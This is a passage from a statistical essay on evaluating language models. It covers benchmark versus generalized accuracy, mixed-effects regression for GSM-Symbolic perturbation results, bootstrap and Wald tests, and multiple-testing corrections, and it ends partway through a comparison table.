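Their data can't show how much larger the true margin is, because they tried only two wordings, which is a very small sample however many trials each one gets. Treating the two as a random sample gives an average accuracy of 62 percent with a 95 percent interval of ±178 points, which covers every possible accuracy. Ball and colleagues suggest generating many rewordings automatically and measuring how much the accuracy varies among them.

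Not all of these changes are trivial. A list with more mangoes gives the model more to count, and people might make more mistakes too. The prompts also didn't ask GPT-4 to write out its steps, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that counting and sorting may be unusually hard for models of this type, so the percentages are a poor guide to later models that reason at length before answering. But Ball and colleagues also found that experience with people is an unreliable guide to which changes should make no difference. That warning still applies to perturbation benchmarks, because whoever writes a variant has to make this judgment.

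### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. The researchers evaluated 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general-knowledge questions in several languages).

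A model's average score can serve as the estimate of both accuracies, but the uncertainty differs. With n questions and K answers to each, Miller's division of the variance gives

SE(benchmark)² = within-question variance / (nK)

SE(generalized)² = between-question variance / n + within-question variance / (nK)

Only generalized accuracy includes the between-question term, because other questions might be easier or harder.

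Two models can therefore differ in benchmark accuracy without a demonstrable difference in generalized accuracy. Imagine that both answer the same 200 questions ten times each and that one leads by 3 points. The lead varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 25 points between questions, because the leading model is far ahead on some and behind on others. Let the within-question variance be 0.08 for each model. For benchmark accuracy, the standard error of the lead is

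√( 2 × 0.08 / 2,000 ) = 0.009

or 0.9 points, so z is 3.4 and the p-value is below 0.001. For generalized accuracy, it is

√( 0.25² / 200 + 2 × 0.08 / 2,000 ) = 0.020

or 2.0 points, so z is 1.5 and the p-value is 0.13. The leading model is almost certainly better at these 200 questions, but it might well trail on another 200. Collecting 100 answers per question instead of ten would cut the standard error for benchmark accuracy to 0.3 points, but for generalized accuracy only to 1.8.

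NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, points out that this can happen with pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond. It also compares three ways of calculating the intervals. The simplest divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. For benchmark accuracy, this gives intervals that are much too wide, because it includes variation from sampling the questions, which a fixed benchmark doesn't have. For generalized accuracy, the simple intervals are valid, but repeated runs make them narrower.

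The narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy came from a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a regression for outcomes such as right or wrong that contains both fixed and random effects. All three methods gave similar accuracy estimates, so the gain was in precision. The GLMM requires extra assumptions, typically including one about the shape of the distribution of question difficulty, and NIST claims the gain only for a well-specified model. Analysts can check some of these assumptions against the data.

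The same statistical models also separate variance between runs from variance between questions. A set of language models averaged roughly 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: Penguins in a Table, which asks word problems about small tables, and Formal Fallacies, which asks whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with Formal Fallacies, results on Penguins in a Table varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. An evaluator who wants to know how well language models handle such tables in general should therefore write more questions. For Formal Fallacies, repeated runs would help more.

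### Is the population imaginary?

Generalized accuracy assumes that the benchmark is a sample from a larger set of questions. But people who write benchmarks rarely draw questions at random. They write the questions that occur to them and discard those that seem too easy or unclear, so a standard error based on random sampling usually doesn't match how the questions were chosen.

It is also hard to say which questions count as similar. On GPQA-Diamond, question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard and found that models with similar accuracy can succeed on different questions. In one such pair, the models' totals differed by only 14 correct answers.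 Accuracy can also depend on what the correct answer is, such as "Yes" or "No", so a new test with more "Yes" answers might look equivalent to its authors but rank the models differently.

How far benchmark questions can be treated as a random sample depends on the benchmark. In GSM-Symbolic, each template's variants are a random sample from a real population, the combinations of names and numbers that the annotators allowed. The 100 templates are also a random sample, drawn from the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. Because that population is finite, the standard error is about 4 percent smaller than it would be for an infinite one. Grade-school problems in general are an imaginary population, and GSM8K was not drawn from it at random, so readers have to judge for themselves how typical the GSM8K problems are.

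That step may not matter for one of the proposed explanations. If models do better on the original questions because they memorised them, the population of interest is public test questions, and GSM8K is a reasonable benchmark to use. But a claim that models can't reason about arithmetic problems needs evidence about the larger population.

Baayen and colleagues answer a version of the objection for psycholinguistics. Participants in psychology experiments are rarely a random sample either, since most come from the local university, but researchers treat them as random because they want to learn about language users everywhere. Language materials, they add, "must be a sample, rather than an exhaustive list", because there are too many possible sentences to list, and the same is true of maths problems. This is a good reason to treat questions as random when the claim is general, but it doesn't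 make a particular set of questions representative. Similarly, results from students may not hold for pensioners, however well the analyst handles the random effects.

I find the comparison with the alternative more persuasive.

A researcher who treats the questions as fixed but still makes a general claim is assuming that any other set of questions would give the same result. This assumption is much stronger than random sampling, and GPT-4's trouble with airedales shows how badly it can fail. Researchers can reject every imagined population of questions and still report benchmark accuracy without contradiction, but they then have to give up general claims about reasoning.

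The standard error for generalized accuracy is therefore usually best read as a minimum. Question writers' habits can add a bias that formulas based on random sampling don't account for, although writers who deliberately spread their questions over many topics may do better than a random draw. Even an effect that is large compared with this standard error supports a general claim only as far as the questions are typical, and a small one gives it little support.

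### Prompts, models and everything else a study holds constant

Studies sample more than questions. In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni argues that a verbal hypothesis and its statistical version must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. Psychologists routinely treat participants as a random sample, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when their conclusions plainly extend to others. Yarkoni argues that this omission can dramatically inflate false-positive rates and often leads to sweeping conclusions with no meaningful connection to the statistics behind them.

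The claim that language models can't reason covers many models, prompts and kinds of problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, but only on grade-school maths and always with eight solved examples in the prompt. For Meta-Llama-3-8B, allowing the perturbation effect to vary between templates raised the standard error of the 7.56-point fall to about 4.1 points. If the effect also varied between prompt formats with a standard deviation of 5 points, a study with one format would have a standard error of √(4.1² + 5²), or about 6.4 points, and the p-value would rise from 0.06 to 0.24. Averaging over five formats would reduce the standard error to about 4.6 points.

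The 5 points are a guess, and a study with a single format can't estimate the actual figure. *DEPART* has a similar limitation. Its analysis includes random terms for each pairing of model, benchmark and language, but none for the combination of all three, because with one score per combination such a term would be indistinguishable from noise. Researchers can either vary a condition or restrict their claim to the version of it they tested.

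The psychologist Daniël Lakens disagrees with Yarkoni's picture of how science generalises. He holds that researchers state a hypothesis in advance and use data only to test it, so they don't infer it from a sample. Yarkoni replies in *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)* that a p-value already refers to results that other samples would produce, so anyone who relies on one is reasoning beyond the data in hand.

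*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), a commentary on Yarkoni's article, raises a different objection. It argues that generalisation comes from theories that explain what different cases have in common, and that observing an effect in many settings can't replace such theories. This argument applies rather well to perturbation benchmarks. The GSM1k comparison, which tested the theory that models had memorised public test questions, is more informative than repeating GSM-Symbolic with ten more prompt formats would be. But the new problems in such a test still represent others that could have been written, so the comparison needs a standard error that treats them as a sample.

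## The mixed model, term by term

The paired comparison reduces the 51 answers on each template to a single difference. A GLMM uses the individual answers and estimates the perturbation effect together with the spread of template difficulty. Długosz and colleagues fitted one for each of their 20 language models. The odds ratio of 0.49 for Meta-Llama-3-8B (95 percent interval 0.25 to 0.91) comes from this analysis.

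### One row per answer

The data for Meta-Llama-3-8B form a table with 5,100 rows, one for each answer. Id is the number of the template. Variant is 0 for an original question and 1 for an altered one, and Correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table might include rows like these:

| Id | Variant | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
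| 2 | 1 | 0 |

The GLMM for this table is

logit P(correct) = b0 + b1 × Variant + u(template)

where u follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s².

"Logit" is another name for the log-odds. The right-hand side can be any number, and the logit link turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. If the right-hand side adds up to x, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−x), which is 50 percent for x = 0, 88 percent for x = 2 and 98 percent for x = 4.

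The intercept b0 is the log-odds of a correct answer to the original version of a template of average difficulty, because Variant and u are both zero there. The fixed effect b1 is the change in log-odds from an original to a variant of the same template, so e^b1 is the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 0.49 means b1 is ln(0.49), or about −0.71.

The random intercept u is positive for easy templates and negative for hard ones. An original and its 50 variants share the same u, so the GLMM treats their results as positively correlated. The variance s² measures how much templates differ in difficulty. For Meta-Llama-3-8B it is 11.25, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.35 in log-odds.

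Statistical software uses a shorthand for the same equation:

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

The tilde separates the outcome from the terms that predict it. In (1|Id), the 1 stands for an intercept, and "|Id" gives each template its own. The software adds the overall intercept, b0, automatically. Writing (1 + Variant|Id) instead would add a random slope, which lets the perturbation effect differ between templates.

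Other evaluations use the same structure for different comparisons. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt a random intercept because it repeats its prompts under several conditions, including with and without web search. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) has several language models answer the same yes/no questions about 200 research papers. It gives each paper a random intercept and treats the questions as fixed effects, which is sensible if the researchers want to ask the same questions about papers they haven't yet seen.

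The logit link is optional. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), which compares chatbots' scores through a programming interface with their scores through the public one, models the probability directly. The effect is then a difference in percentage points, which is easier to read. But such a model can predict probabilities below zero or above 100 percent, and it assumes that an effect is the same number of percentage points on an easy question as on a moderately difficult one.

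### Partial pooling

There are two simpler ways to treat difficulty. Ordinary logistic regression leaves out u, so it treats every template as equally difficult, and gives the pooled odds ratio of 0.74. The other way is to give each template its own coefficient, estimated from that template's answers alone. A template with 51 right answers out of 51 then has infinite log-odds, as if the language model could never get it wrong. Separate coefficients also distort the effect when there are few answers per question. With one original and one variant for each question, the estimated odds ratio tends towards the square of the true one, which would turn 0.49 into 0.24.

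The GLMM uses a compromise called partial pooling, which estimates each template's difficulty from its own answers and from the distribution of difficulty across all templates. In the running example, 51 right answers out of 51 give an estimated chance of about 99 percent of answering each variant correctly. With only the original and one variant, both answered correctly, the estimate would be 87 percent, because two answers are weak evidence that a template is very easy. The estimate for a template with 40 of its 50 variants right stays at about 80 percent.

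With 51 answers per template, pooling changes little except at the extremes. It matters more in benchmarks that ask each question once or twice.

The estimated difficulties can also be useful in themselves. NIST analyzed 22 language models and found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for them than the physics and biology questions. NIST also suggests using such estimates to find potentially problematic questions. For example, an unexpectedly hard question may have an error in its answer key.

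### Half the odds, 7.6 points

An odds ratio of 0.49 means that altering a question roughly halves the odds of a right answer, yet the overall score falls by only 7.56 points. The table shows how both can be true, using the published estimates for Meta-Llama-3-8B and a b0 of 0.48, which makes the average over all templates 55 percent on the original questions.

| Difficulty of the template | Original | Variant | Fall in points |
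|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations harder than average | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| One standard deviation harder | 5.4% | 2.7% | 2.7 |
| Average | 61.8% | 44.2% | 17.6 |
| One standard deviation easier | 97.9% | 95.8% | 2.1 |
| Two standard deviations easier | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.1 |

The odds ratio is 0.49 in every row, but the drop in accuracy depends on the template's difficulty. Accuracy falls by almost 18 percentage points on a template of average difficulty and by very little on templates that the language model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Averaging over the full range of difficulty gives 55.0 percent on the originals and 47.5 percent on the variants, almost exactly the observed scores.

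A small change b1 in log-odds changes a probability p by about b1 × p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.02 when p is 98 percent. Its average over the templates is 0.105, so a change of −0.71 in log-odds lowers the score by about 0.71 × 0.105 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points.

The 0.49 is a conditional odds ratio, which compares answers within a given template, and the 0.74 is a marginal odds ratio, which compares overall scores. The two can differ even when the effect is the same in every group, because odds ratios are non-collapsible.

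*Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) illustrates this with two equally large groups of patients. Treatment raises the odds of the outcome from 1 to 5 in one group and from 10 to 50 in the other, so the odds ratio is 5 in both. But across both groups combined, the probability of the outcome rises from 70.5 to 90.7 percent, an odds ratio of 4.1. There is no confounding, because each group makes up the same share of the treated patients as of the untreated patients.

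An approximation due to Zeger and colleagues, which Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, recommend as one way of converting between the two, is

marginal b1 ≈ conditional b1 / √(1 + 0.346 s²)

For Meta-Llama-3-8B, the divisor is √(1 + 0.346 × 11.25) = 2.21. Dividing −0.71 by 2.21 gives −0.32, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.72. Averaging the probabilities over all templates, without the approximation, gives an odds ratio of 0.74, the same as the raw scores.

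The divisor is always at least 1, so the marginal odds ratio is closer to 1 than the conditional one, and the gap widens as templates differ more in difficulty. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) fitted a GLMM with a random intercept per test item to the answers of seven language models. Llama 2's intercept was 0.752, which corresponds to 68 percent accuracy on an item of average difficulty, while its mean accuracy was 66 percent.

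The conditional odds ratio describes how altering a particular question affects the chance of a right answer, while the marginal odds ratio, or simply the difference in percentage points, describes how the overall score changes. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) points out that the overall difference in percentage points is an average of the differences within groups. A conditional odds ratio has no such interpretation for the whole population, even when it is the same for everyone.

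The distinction matters less for a significance test. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) notes that if the effect is zero on every template, the conditional and marginal log odds ratios are both zero. A test of the conditional effect in the GLMM therefore has the same null hypothesis as a test of the difference in scores.

Confusing the two kinds of estimate can cause prediction errors. In the running example, setting u to zero gives 62 percent for the originals, which is the chance on a template of average difficulty. The average chance over all templates is 55 percent. Pavlou and colleagues found that medical researchers had made this mistake when predicting risks for patients at new hospitals. In their simulations, the predicted risks became too extreme, especially when hospitals differed more. Averaging over the distribution of u corrected the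 problem.

### How much of the variation comes from the templates

One way to interpret s² is to imagine that each answer has a hidden score, and that the answer is right if this score is above zero. The hidden score is b0 + b1 × Variant + u plus random noise. In a model with a logit link, the noise follows a logistic distribution, which has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The share of the variance that comes from the templates is

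s² / (s² + π²/3) = 11.25 / (11.25 + 3.29) = 0.77

Differences in template difficulty account for about 77 percent of the hidden variation between answers of the same type. In the simulations by Pavlou and colleagues, the largest share was 30 percent, which was enough to make the incorrect predictions clearly too extreme.

The formula for the design effect needs the correlation between right-or-wrong answers, not the 77 percent, which describes the hidden scores. The fitted GLMM implies that this correlation is about 0.58, close to the 0.59 calculated from the spread of the 50 test sets.

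### Templates that are always right or always wrong

Meta-Llama-3-8B got all 51 questions right or all 51 wrong on 23 of the 100 templates. These templates contribute almost nothing to the estimated odds ratio.

To see why, suppose that a language model gets k of a template's 51 questions right, and someone has to guess whether the original is one of them. Under the GLMM,

odds that the original is right = (1 / OR) × k / (51 − k)

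where OR is the conditional odds ratio. The template's difficulty has dropped out. If k is 17 and altering the question makes no difference, the original has a one-in-three chance of being among the right answers. If the odds ratio is 0.49, the chance is about one in two. Whether the original was in fact right is therefore evidence about the odds ratio.

The original is certainly right if k is 51 and certainly wrong if k is 0, whatever the odds ratio, so such a template provides no direct evidence about the size of the effect. It still helps the GLMM to estimate b0 and s², and through them it has a very small influence on the estimated odds ratio.

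McNemar's test uses the same logic when it drops pairs whose result did not change. In the remaining pairs, the odds that the original is the right one are 1/OR. The ratio of losses to gains, b/c, therefore estimates the inverse of the conditional odds ratio, and it can be much further from 1 than the ratio calculated from the two overall scores.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected 16 written-out solutions per question from each of ten language models and tested whether longer solutions were more often right. Hard questions tend to produce both longer solutions and more mistakes, which would distort a raw comparison, so the researchers compared solutions to the same question. They left out questions whose 16 solutions were all right or all wrong because "they provide no signal". Within questions, shorter solutions were generally more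 accurate. Whenever a within-question correlation was significant, a GLMM with a random intercept per question also showed a significant effect in the same direction.

These 23 templates are informative, however, about a difference in percentage points, because each counts as a fall of zero in the 7.56-point average. Templates with uniform results become more common as a benchmark gets easier. Gemma-2-27b-it, which scores about 90 percent, had uniform results on 56 templates, so its odds ratio depends mainly on the other 44.

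### The Rasch model and many language models at once

Educational testing has used almost the same equation since 1960, when the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model of test results:

logit P(correct) = ability of the person − difficulty of the item

The Rasch model is the simplest model in item response theory, the branch of statistics that analyses exams. In the GLMM for a single language model, b0 corresponds to ability and −u to difficulty. The GLMM adds the perturbation effect b1, which makes every variant harder than its original by the same amount.

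*Item Response Theory* (2021), an overview of the field, describes many item response models as special cases of GLMMs. The two differ mainly in how people have used them. Exam boards want to measure each test-taker, while researchers using GLMMs usually want to know how some condition affects the outcome.

The connection makes it easy to extend the analysis to several language models. Each gets its own ability, and all of them share the item difficulties:

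logit P(correct) = b0 + b1 × Variant + u(template) + w(language model)

The effects u and w are crossed, like those of words and participants in psycholinguistics. In the Rasch model, w is the difference between a person's ability and the average. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) likewise equates a human learner's ability with the fixed part of the equation plus that learner's random effect. *Fitting Bayesian item response models in Stata and Stan* (2016) gives code for two versions of the Rasch model, one with random intercepts for people only and one with random intercepts for both people and items.

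Whether w should be fixed or random depends on the claim. The study of seven language models treated them as fixed because its purpose was to compare those seven. It found large differences between them, although their pooled accuracy was not significantly different from chance. The comparison of chatbot interfaces treated its chatbots as a sample. The variance between questions was 0.040, ten times the variance between chatbots (0.004).

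The extended equation makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the perturbation effect is the same for every language model, which an analyst can relax by giving each one its own effect. The second is that a template's difficulty relative to the other templates is the same for every language model. Luo and colleagues found that language models with similar accuracy can succeed on different questions, which suggests that the second assumption is often wrong. Długosz and colleagues avoided both assumptions by fitting a separate GLMM for each language model. However, separate fits can't share information, and their 20 results aren't independent, since all 20 language models answered the same questions.

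### Regression or subtraction

In *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, a conference talk from the software company Posit, Kuhn and Couch (2025) argue that evaluators should use regression models instead of separate formulas for each kind of standard error. They concede that Miller's paper on error bars is "not wrong statistically" but call it "very myopic". In their view, existing regression methods handle nearly every variation of the problem. Right-or-wrong answers, partial credit and rankings each have a suitable type of model, and an analyst can add a random effect for human graders as easily as one for questions.

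Their example has 25 questions about the programming language R, which three language models answered three times each. The grades were incorrect, partially correct and correct. A formula based on averages would require a decision about how much a partially correct answer is worth. Kuhn and Couch used an ordinal regression, which needs only the order of the grades, with a random intercept for each question. Claude 4 Sonnet's odds of a better grade were 1.73 times those of GPT 4.1, with a p-value of 0.156. (The talk labels the interval of 0.92 to 3.26 as 95 percent, but the p-value implies that it is a 90 percent interval.)

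They also fitted a Bayesian version, which gave a 92.3 percent probability that Claude 4 Sonnet is better than GPT 4.1. They prefer this result because it is easier to explain. It contains little new information, though, because half the p-value is 0.078, and subtracting that from 1 gives 92.2 percent.

Kuhn and Couch are right about the GLMM's flexibility, as GSM-Symbolic illustrates. The variants of each template contain numbers of different sizes. A GLMM can include number size as a predictor, and Długosz and colleagues did this in a second analysis. The paired comparison first averages the 50 variants of each template, which discards the information about number size.

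The GLMM has a smaller advantage on the basic question of whether scores fall. For Meta-Llama-3-8B, the paired difference has a p-value of about 0.02, using the correlation from the spread of the test sets, and the GLMM's is 0.026. The paired difference is also easier to understand and requires fewer assumptions. It needs enough independent templates for the normal approximation to work, but it doesn't assume a particular distribution of difficulty or the same effect on every template.

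The GLMM assumes that template difficulties follow a normal distribution. With the published estimates, this assumption predicts about 21 templates whose 51 questions are all answered correctly or all answered incorrectly. The actual number is 23, so the assumption looks reasonable here. It could fail badly on a benchmark made up mostly of trivial and nearly impossible questions, with few in between.

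The model also assumes that a template's difficulty is unrelated to the predictors. Pavlou and colleagues warn that an estimated effect is biased if, for example, clusters with higher values of a predictor also have higher underlying risk. The estimate for Variant would be biased in this way if a benchmark had more variants for its easy templates. GSM-Symbolic avoids this problem because every template has exactly one original and 50 variants.

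The assumption of a constant effect across templates is harder to defend. If Meta-Llama-3-8B had memorised 14 of the originals and altering the others made no difference, the odds ratio would be far below 0.49 on most of the 14 and exactly 1 on the other templates, so 0.49 would describe hardly any template. The average fall would still be 7.56 points, and the standard error of the paired difference would already include the variation between templates. Długosz and colleagues rely less on the assumption by resampling whole templates to calculate their interval, but their estimate still summarises a varying effect with one number.

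The GSM-Symbolic data contain little information about this variation because each template has only one original. One rough check is to count the templates where the result on the original differs from the share of correct answers on the variants by more than 80 percentage points. A constant odds ratio of 0.49 predicts about five such templates, and there were three. This is consistent with a constant effect, but also with many kinds of varying effect.

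An analyst can use generalised estimating equations (GEE) to fit a regression without the assumption about template difficulties. *Analyzing Clustered Data* explains that GEE models how the average outcome depends on the predictors and adjusts the standard errors for clustering, without requiring a full distribution for the answers. For Meta-Llama-3-8B, it would estimate the marginal odds ratio of 0.74. Like a GLMM, GEE can include other predictors, but it does not estimate template difficulty.

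## From a fitted model to a p-value

The GLMM for Meta-Llama-3-8B has three numbers to estimate, b0, b1 and s², and the p-value concerns only b1. Software estimates all three by maximum likelihood, searching for the values that make the observed answers most probable. But the probability of those answers also depends on how hard each of the 100 templates is, which nobody observes.

### Averaging over unknown difficulties

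Suppose there are three equally common kinds of template, and a language model solves 10, 50 and 90 percent of their versions, respectively. The chance that it solves two versions of a randomly chosen template is (0.1² + 0.5² + 0.9²) / 3, or about 0.36. If every template were of the middle kind, the chance would be 0.25. When versions of the same template tend to be solved or missed together, the data are more probable if difficulty varies between templates, so the fitted s² is above zero.

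The GLMM averages over a continuous range of difficulties instead of three kinds. The likelihood of one template's results is

L(template) = ∫ P(its 51 results | b0, b1, u) φ(u) du

where φ is the normal curve with variance s². Multiplying over the 100 templates gives the likelihood of the whole data set.

This integral has no exact formula. The usual shortcut is the Laplace approximation, which is the default in lme4, the R package that Długosz and colleagues used. It replaces the curve inside the integral with a bell curve that peaks at the same value of u and has the same height and curvature there, because the area under a bell curve is easy to calculate.

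The approximation works well for a template with many answers and a mixed result. With s² = 11.25 and a language model that solves half the versions of an average template, it is off by about half a percent if about half of a template's 51 answers are right. If all 51 are right, it gives 0.099 instead of the exact 0.104, an error of 5 percent. The curve is then lopsided, because a perfect result is about equally likely whether the template is easy or extremely easy. This error matters little because such templates hardly affect the odds ratio. With only one or two answers per question, the approximation can be much worse, and evaluating the curve at several points (adaptive quadrature) is safer.

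### Wald and likelihood-ratio tests

The Wald test divides the estimate of b1 by its standard error and compares the result with a normal curve. The software calculates the standard error from how sharply the likelihood curves at its peak. If the peak is sharp, even slightly different values of b1 fit the data much worse, so the standard error is small.

The first version of the paper by Długosz and colleagues used this test. For Meta-Llama-3-8B, that version reports an odds ratio of 0.50, so b1 is −0.69, with a standard error of 0.30. That gives z = −2.31 and a p-value of 0.021. The 95 percent interval for b1 is −0.69 ± 1.96 × 0.30, which corresponds to odds ratios from 0.28 to 0.90.

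A likelihood-ratio test fits the GLMM twice, once with b1 free and once with b1 fixed at zero, and compares how probable the data are under each:

LR = 2 × (ln L with b1 − ln L without b1)

If altering the questions has no effect, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time. In large samples LR is usually close to the square of the Wald z, which for Meta-Llama-3-8B is 5.3.

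The Wald and likelihood-ratio tests can give conflicting results when scores are near 0 or 100 percent. If a language model gets 50 of 100 questions right under one prompt and 90 of another 100 under a second, the Wald z for the difference in log-odds is 5.7. If the second score is 99 instead of 90, the effect is larger, but z falls to 4.5 because the standard error grows faster than the estimate. The likelihood-ratio statistic (LR) rises with the effect, from 41 to 77. The likelihood-ratio test is therefore the better of the two on a nearly saturated benchmark.

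Both tests still assume that the GLMM is correctly specified. If the perturbation effect varies between templates, or if difficulty is far from normally distributed, both can give the wrong p-value.

### Resampling whole templates

In the revised version of their paper, Długosz and colleagues replaced the Wald test with a cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling whole items with all their answers. The steps for each language model are:

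1. Draw 100 templates at random from the 100, with replacement. Each brings its original and all 50 variants. Some templates appear several times, and about 37 don't appear at all.
2. Refit the GLMM to this new data set and record b1.
3. Repeat until there are 2,000 resamples.
4. Discard the refits that failed numerically.
5. Count the share of the remaining estimates above zero and the share below, and double the smaller share to get the p-value.

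The p-value of 0.026 for Meta-Llama-3-8B means that 26 of the 2,000 usable refits gave an odds ratio above 1. The middle 95 percent of the estimates form the confidence interval, 0.25 to 0.91, which is slightly wider than the Wald interval.

A bootstrap p-value varies from run to run. A count of 26 typically varies by about five, so a second run could easily give 0.021 or 0.031. More resamples reduce this variation. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 in *DRIFTLENS*, an Amazon study of whether stored facts about a user, such as age or occupation, change the steps of a language model's reasoning on open-ended questions. Like Długosz and colleagues, they combined a random intercept per question with resampling of whole questions. They measured each change against a baseline, the change that meaningless additions such as extra punctuation produce. They recalculated this baseline in every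 resample, so their intervals also include its uncertainty.

The choice of test affects the main result. The first version of the GSM-Symbolic re-analysis found significant effects in ten of the 20 language models, and the revision found them in eight. The two that were no longer significant were gemma-2-2b, whose original fit had failed, and Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a Wald p-value of 0.027. The revision contains 132 tests of an effect: 20 with the original prompt, 32 with other prompts, and 80 from a larger GLMM that includes number size. The Wald and bootstrap tests differed on significance in 14 of these, and 11 of the 14 were significant only under Wald.

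Some of these disagreements are very close. Under a prompt that asks for a short Python function, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell by 4.4 points on the variants and Meta-Llama-3-8B's rose by 7.1. Their Wald p-values were 0.093 and 0.025. Their bootstrap p-values both round to 0.050, but each reverses the Wald result. The published figures imply that 47 of Phi-3.5-mini's 1,898 usable refits gave an estimate of the opposite sign, for a p-value of 0.0495, which is just significant. For Meta-Llama-3-8B, 50 of 2,000 did, for a p-value of exactly 0.050, which is not significant. One more such refit for Phi-3.5-mini, or one fewer for Meta-Llama-3-8B, would change that model's result, so it makes little sense to treat the two cases as different kinds of finding.

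### When a fit fails

Fitting a model by maximum likelihood requires a numerical search. The search or the calculation after it can go wrong, and the result may still look normal in a table.

In the first version, gemma-2-2b's accuracy fell 3.1 points, from 24.0 percent on the originals to 20.9 percent on the variants. Its odds ratio was 0.73, with a 95 percent interval from 0.73 to 0.73 and a z of −711. The implied standard error is about 0.0004, while the other 19 language models have standard errors between 0.27 and 0.48. With a standard error of 0.30, z would be about −1 and the p-value about 0.3. The reported p-value is instead below 0.001, as it is for Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 20 points.

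Długosz and colleagues suspect a numerical problem in inverting the Hessian, the table of curvatures from which the software calculates standard errors. The estimate itself may be fine. The same language model's results gave another such fit, with a z of −1,016, under a prompt with separate headings for the given data and the solution. The first version flagged the gemma-2-2b fit as degenerate but still counted it among its ten significant results. An interval with no width is a clear warning sign, but a reader who sees only p-values can't see it.

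The bootstrap doesn't need the Hessian to compute a p-value, since it uses the spread of the refitted estimates instead of the standard error. But refits can fail too. With the two prompts that ask for Python code, between 1,844 and 2,000 of the 2,000 refits for each language model were usable.

Discarding the failed refits is harmless only if failure is unrelated to the size of the estimate. For Phi-3.5-mini, 102 refits are missing under the short Python prompt. The p-value would be 0.047 if none of them had fallen on the far side of zero and 0.149 if all of them had. The second case is unlikely, but the range shows why a study should report the number of usable refits, as Długosz and colleagues do.

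### Random slopes

The GLMM that Długosz and colleagues fitted has no random slope. With one, the equation becomes

logit P(correct) = b0 + (b1 + v(template)) × Variant + u(template)

Here v is a template's perturbation effect minus the average effect, and it follows a normal distribution with mean zero. The fit now estimates the variance of v and usually its correlation with u, since hard templates may react more strongly than easy ones. The fixed effect b1 is now the average effect over templates.

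Leaving out the slope can make chance differences look significant. In the earlier comparison of 50 names-only and 50 numbers-only variants of each of 100 templates, the standard error is 0.7 points if the within-template correlation is 0.5 and the difference is the same on every template. If the difference instead varies between templates, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, the correct standard error is √(0.7² + 1.0²), or 1.2 points. A test that still uses 0.7 gives a false positive about 26 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

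Barr and colleagues showed this inflation by simulation in 2013. They recommended that a study designed to test a hypothesis include every random slope its design allows. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues replied in *Balancing Type I error and power in linear mixed models* (2017) with simulations showing that, when effects vary little between items, always including the slopes reduces power without a worthwhile reduction in false positives. They recommend keeping a slope only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. Complex models also fail to converge more often, which in practice leads researchers to use simpler ones.

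Omitting the random slope matters less in GSM-Symbolic than in the example with 50 variants of each kind. Each template has only one original, so the noise in that single answer accounts for most of the standard error, which is about 3.6 points. If the effect varied across templates with a standard deviation of 10 points, the false-positive rate would rise only from 5 to about 6 percent. With a standard deviation of 25 points, it would rise to about 11 percent. Having only one original per template would also make a random slope hard to estimate.

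Resampling templates should make up for part of the omission. Each template brings its own perturbation effect into a resample, so if the effects differ, the refitted values of b1 spread out more and the p-value rises. This is an inference from how the bootstrap works, and it fits the fact that in most disagreements, the result was significant only under Wald. Resampling can't fully replace random slopes, because it doesn't turn b1 into the average effect that a random-slope model would estimate. The bootstrap intervals also aren't always wider than the Wald intervals. Phi-3.5-mini's is slightly narrower under the short Python prompt.

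### Correcting for many tests

If 20 unaffected language models are tested independently at the 0.05 threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 percent, but it misses many real effects.

The Holm procedure limits the chance of any false positive to the same level as the Bonferroni correction, but misses fewer real effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With four p-values, one for each language model, it multiplies the smallest by 4, the next by 3 and the next by 2, and leaves the largest unchanged.

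| Language model | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| B | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.030 | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
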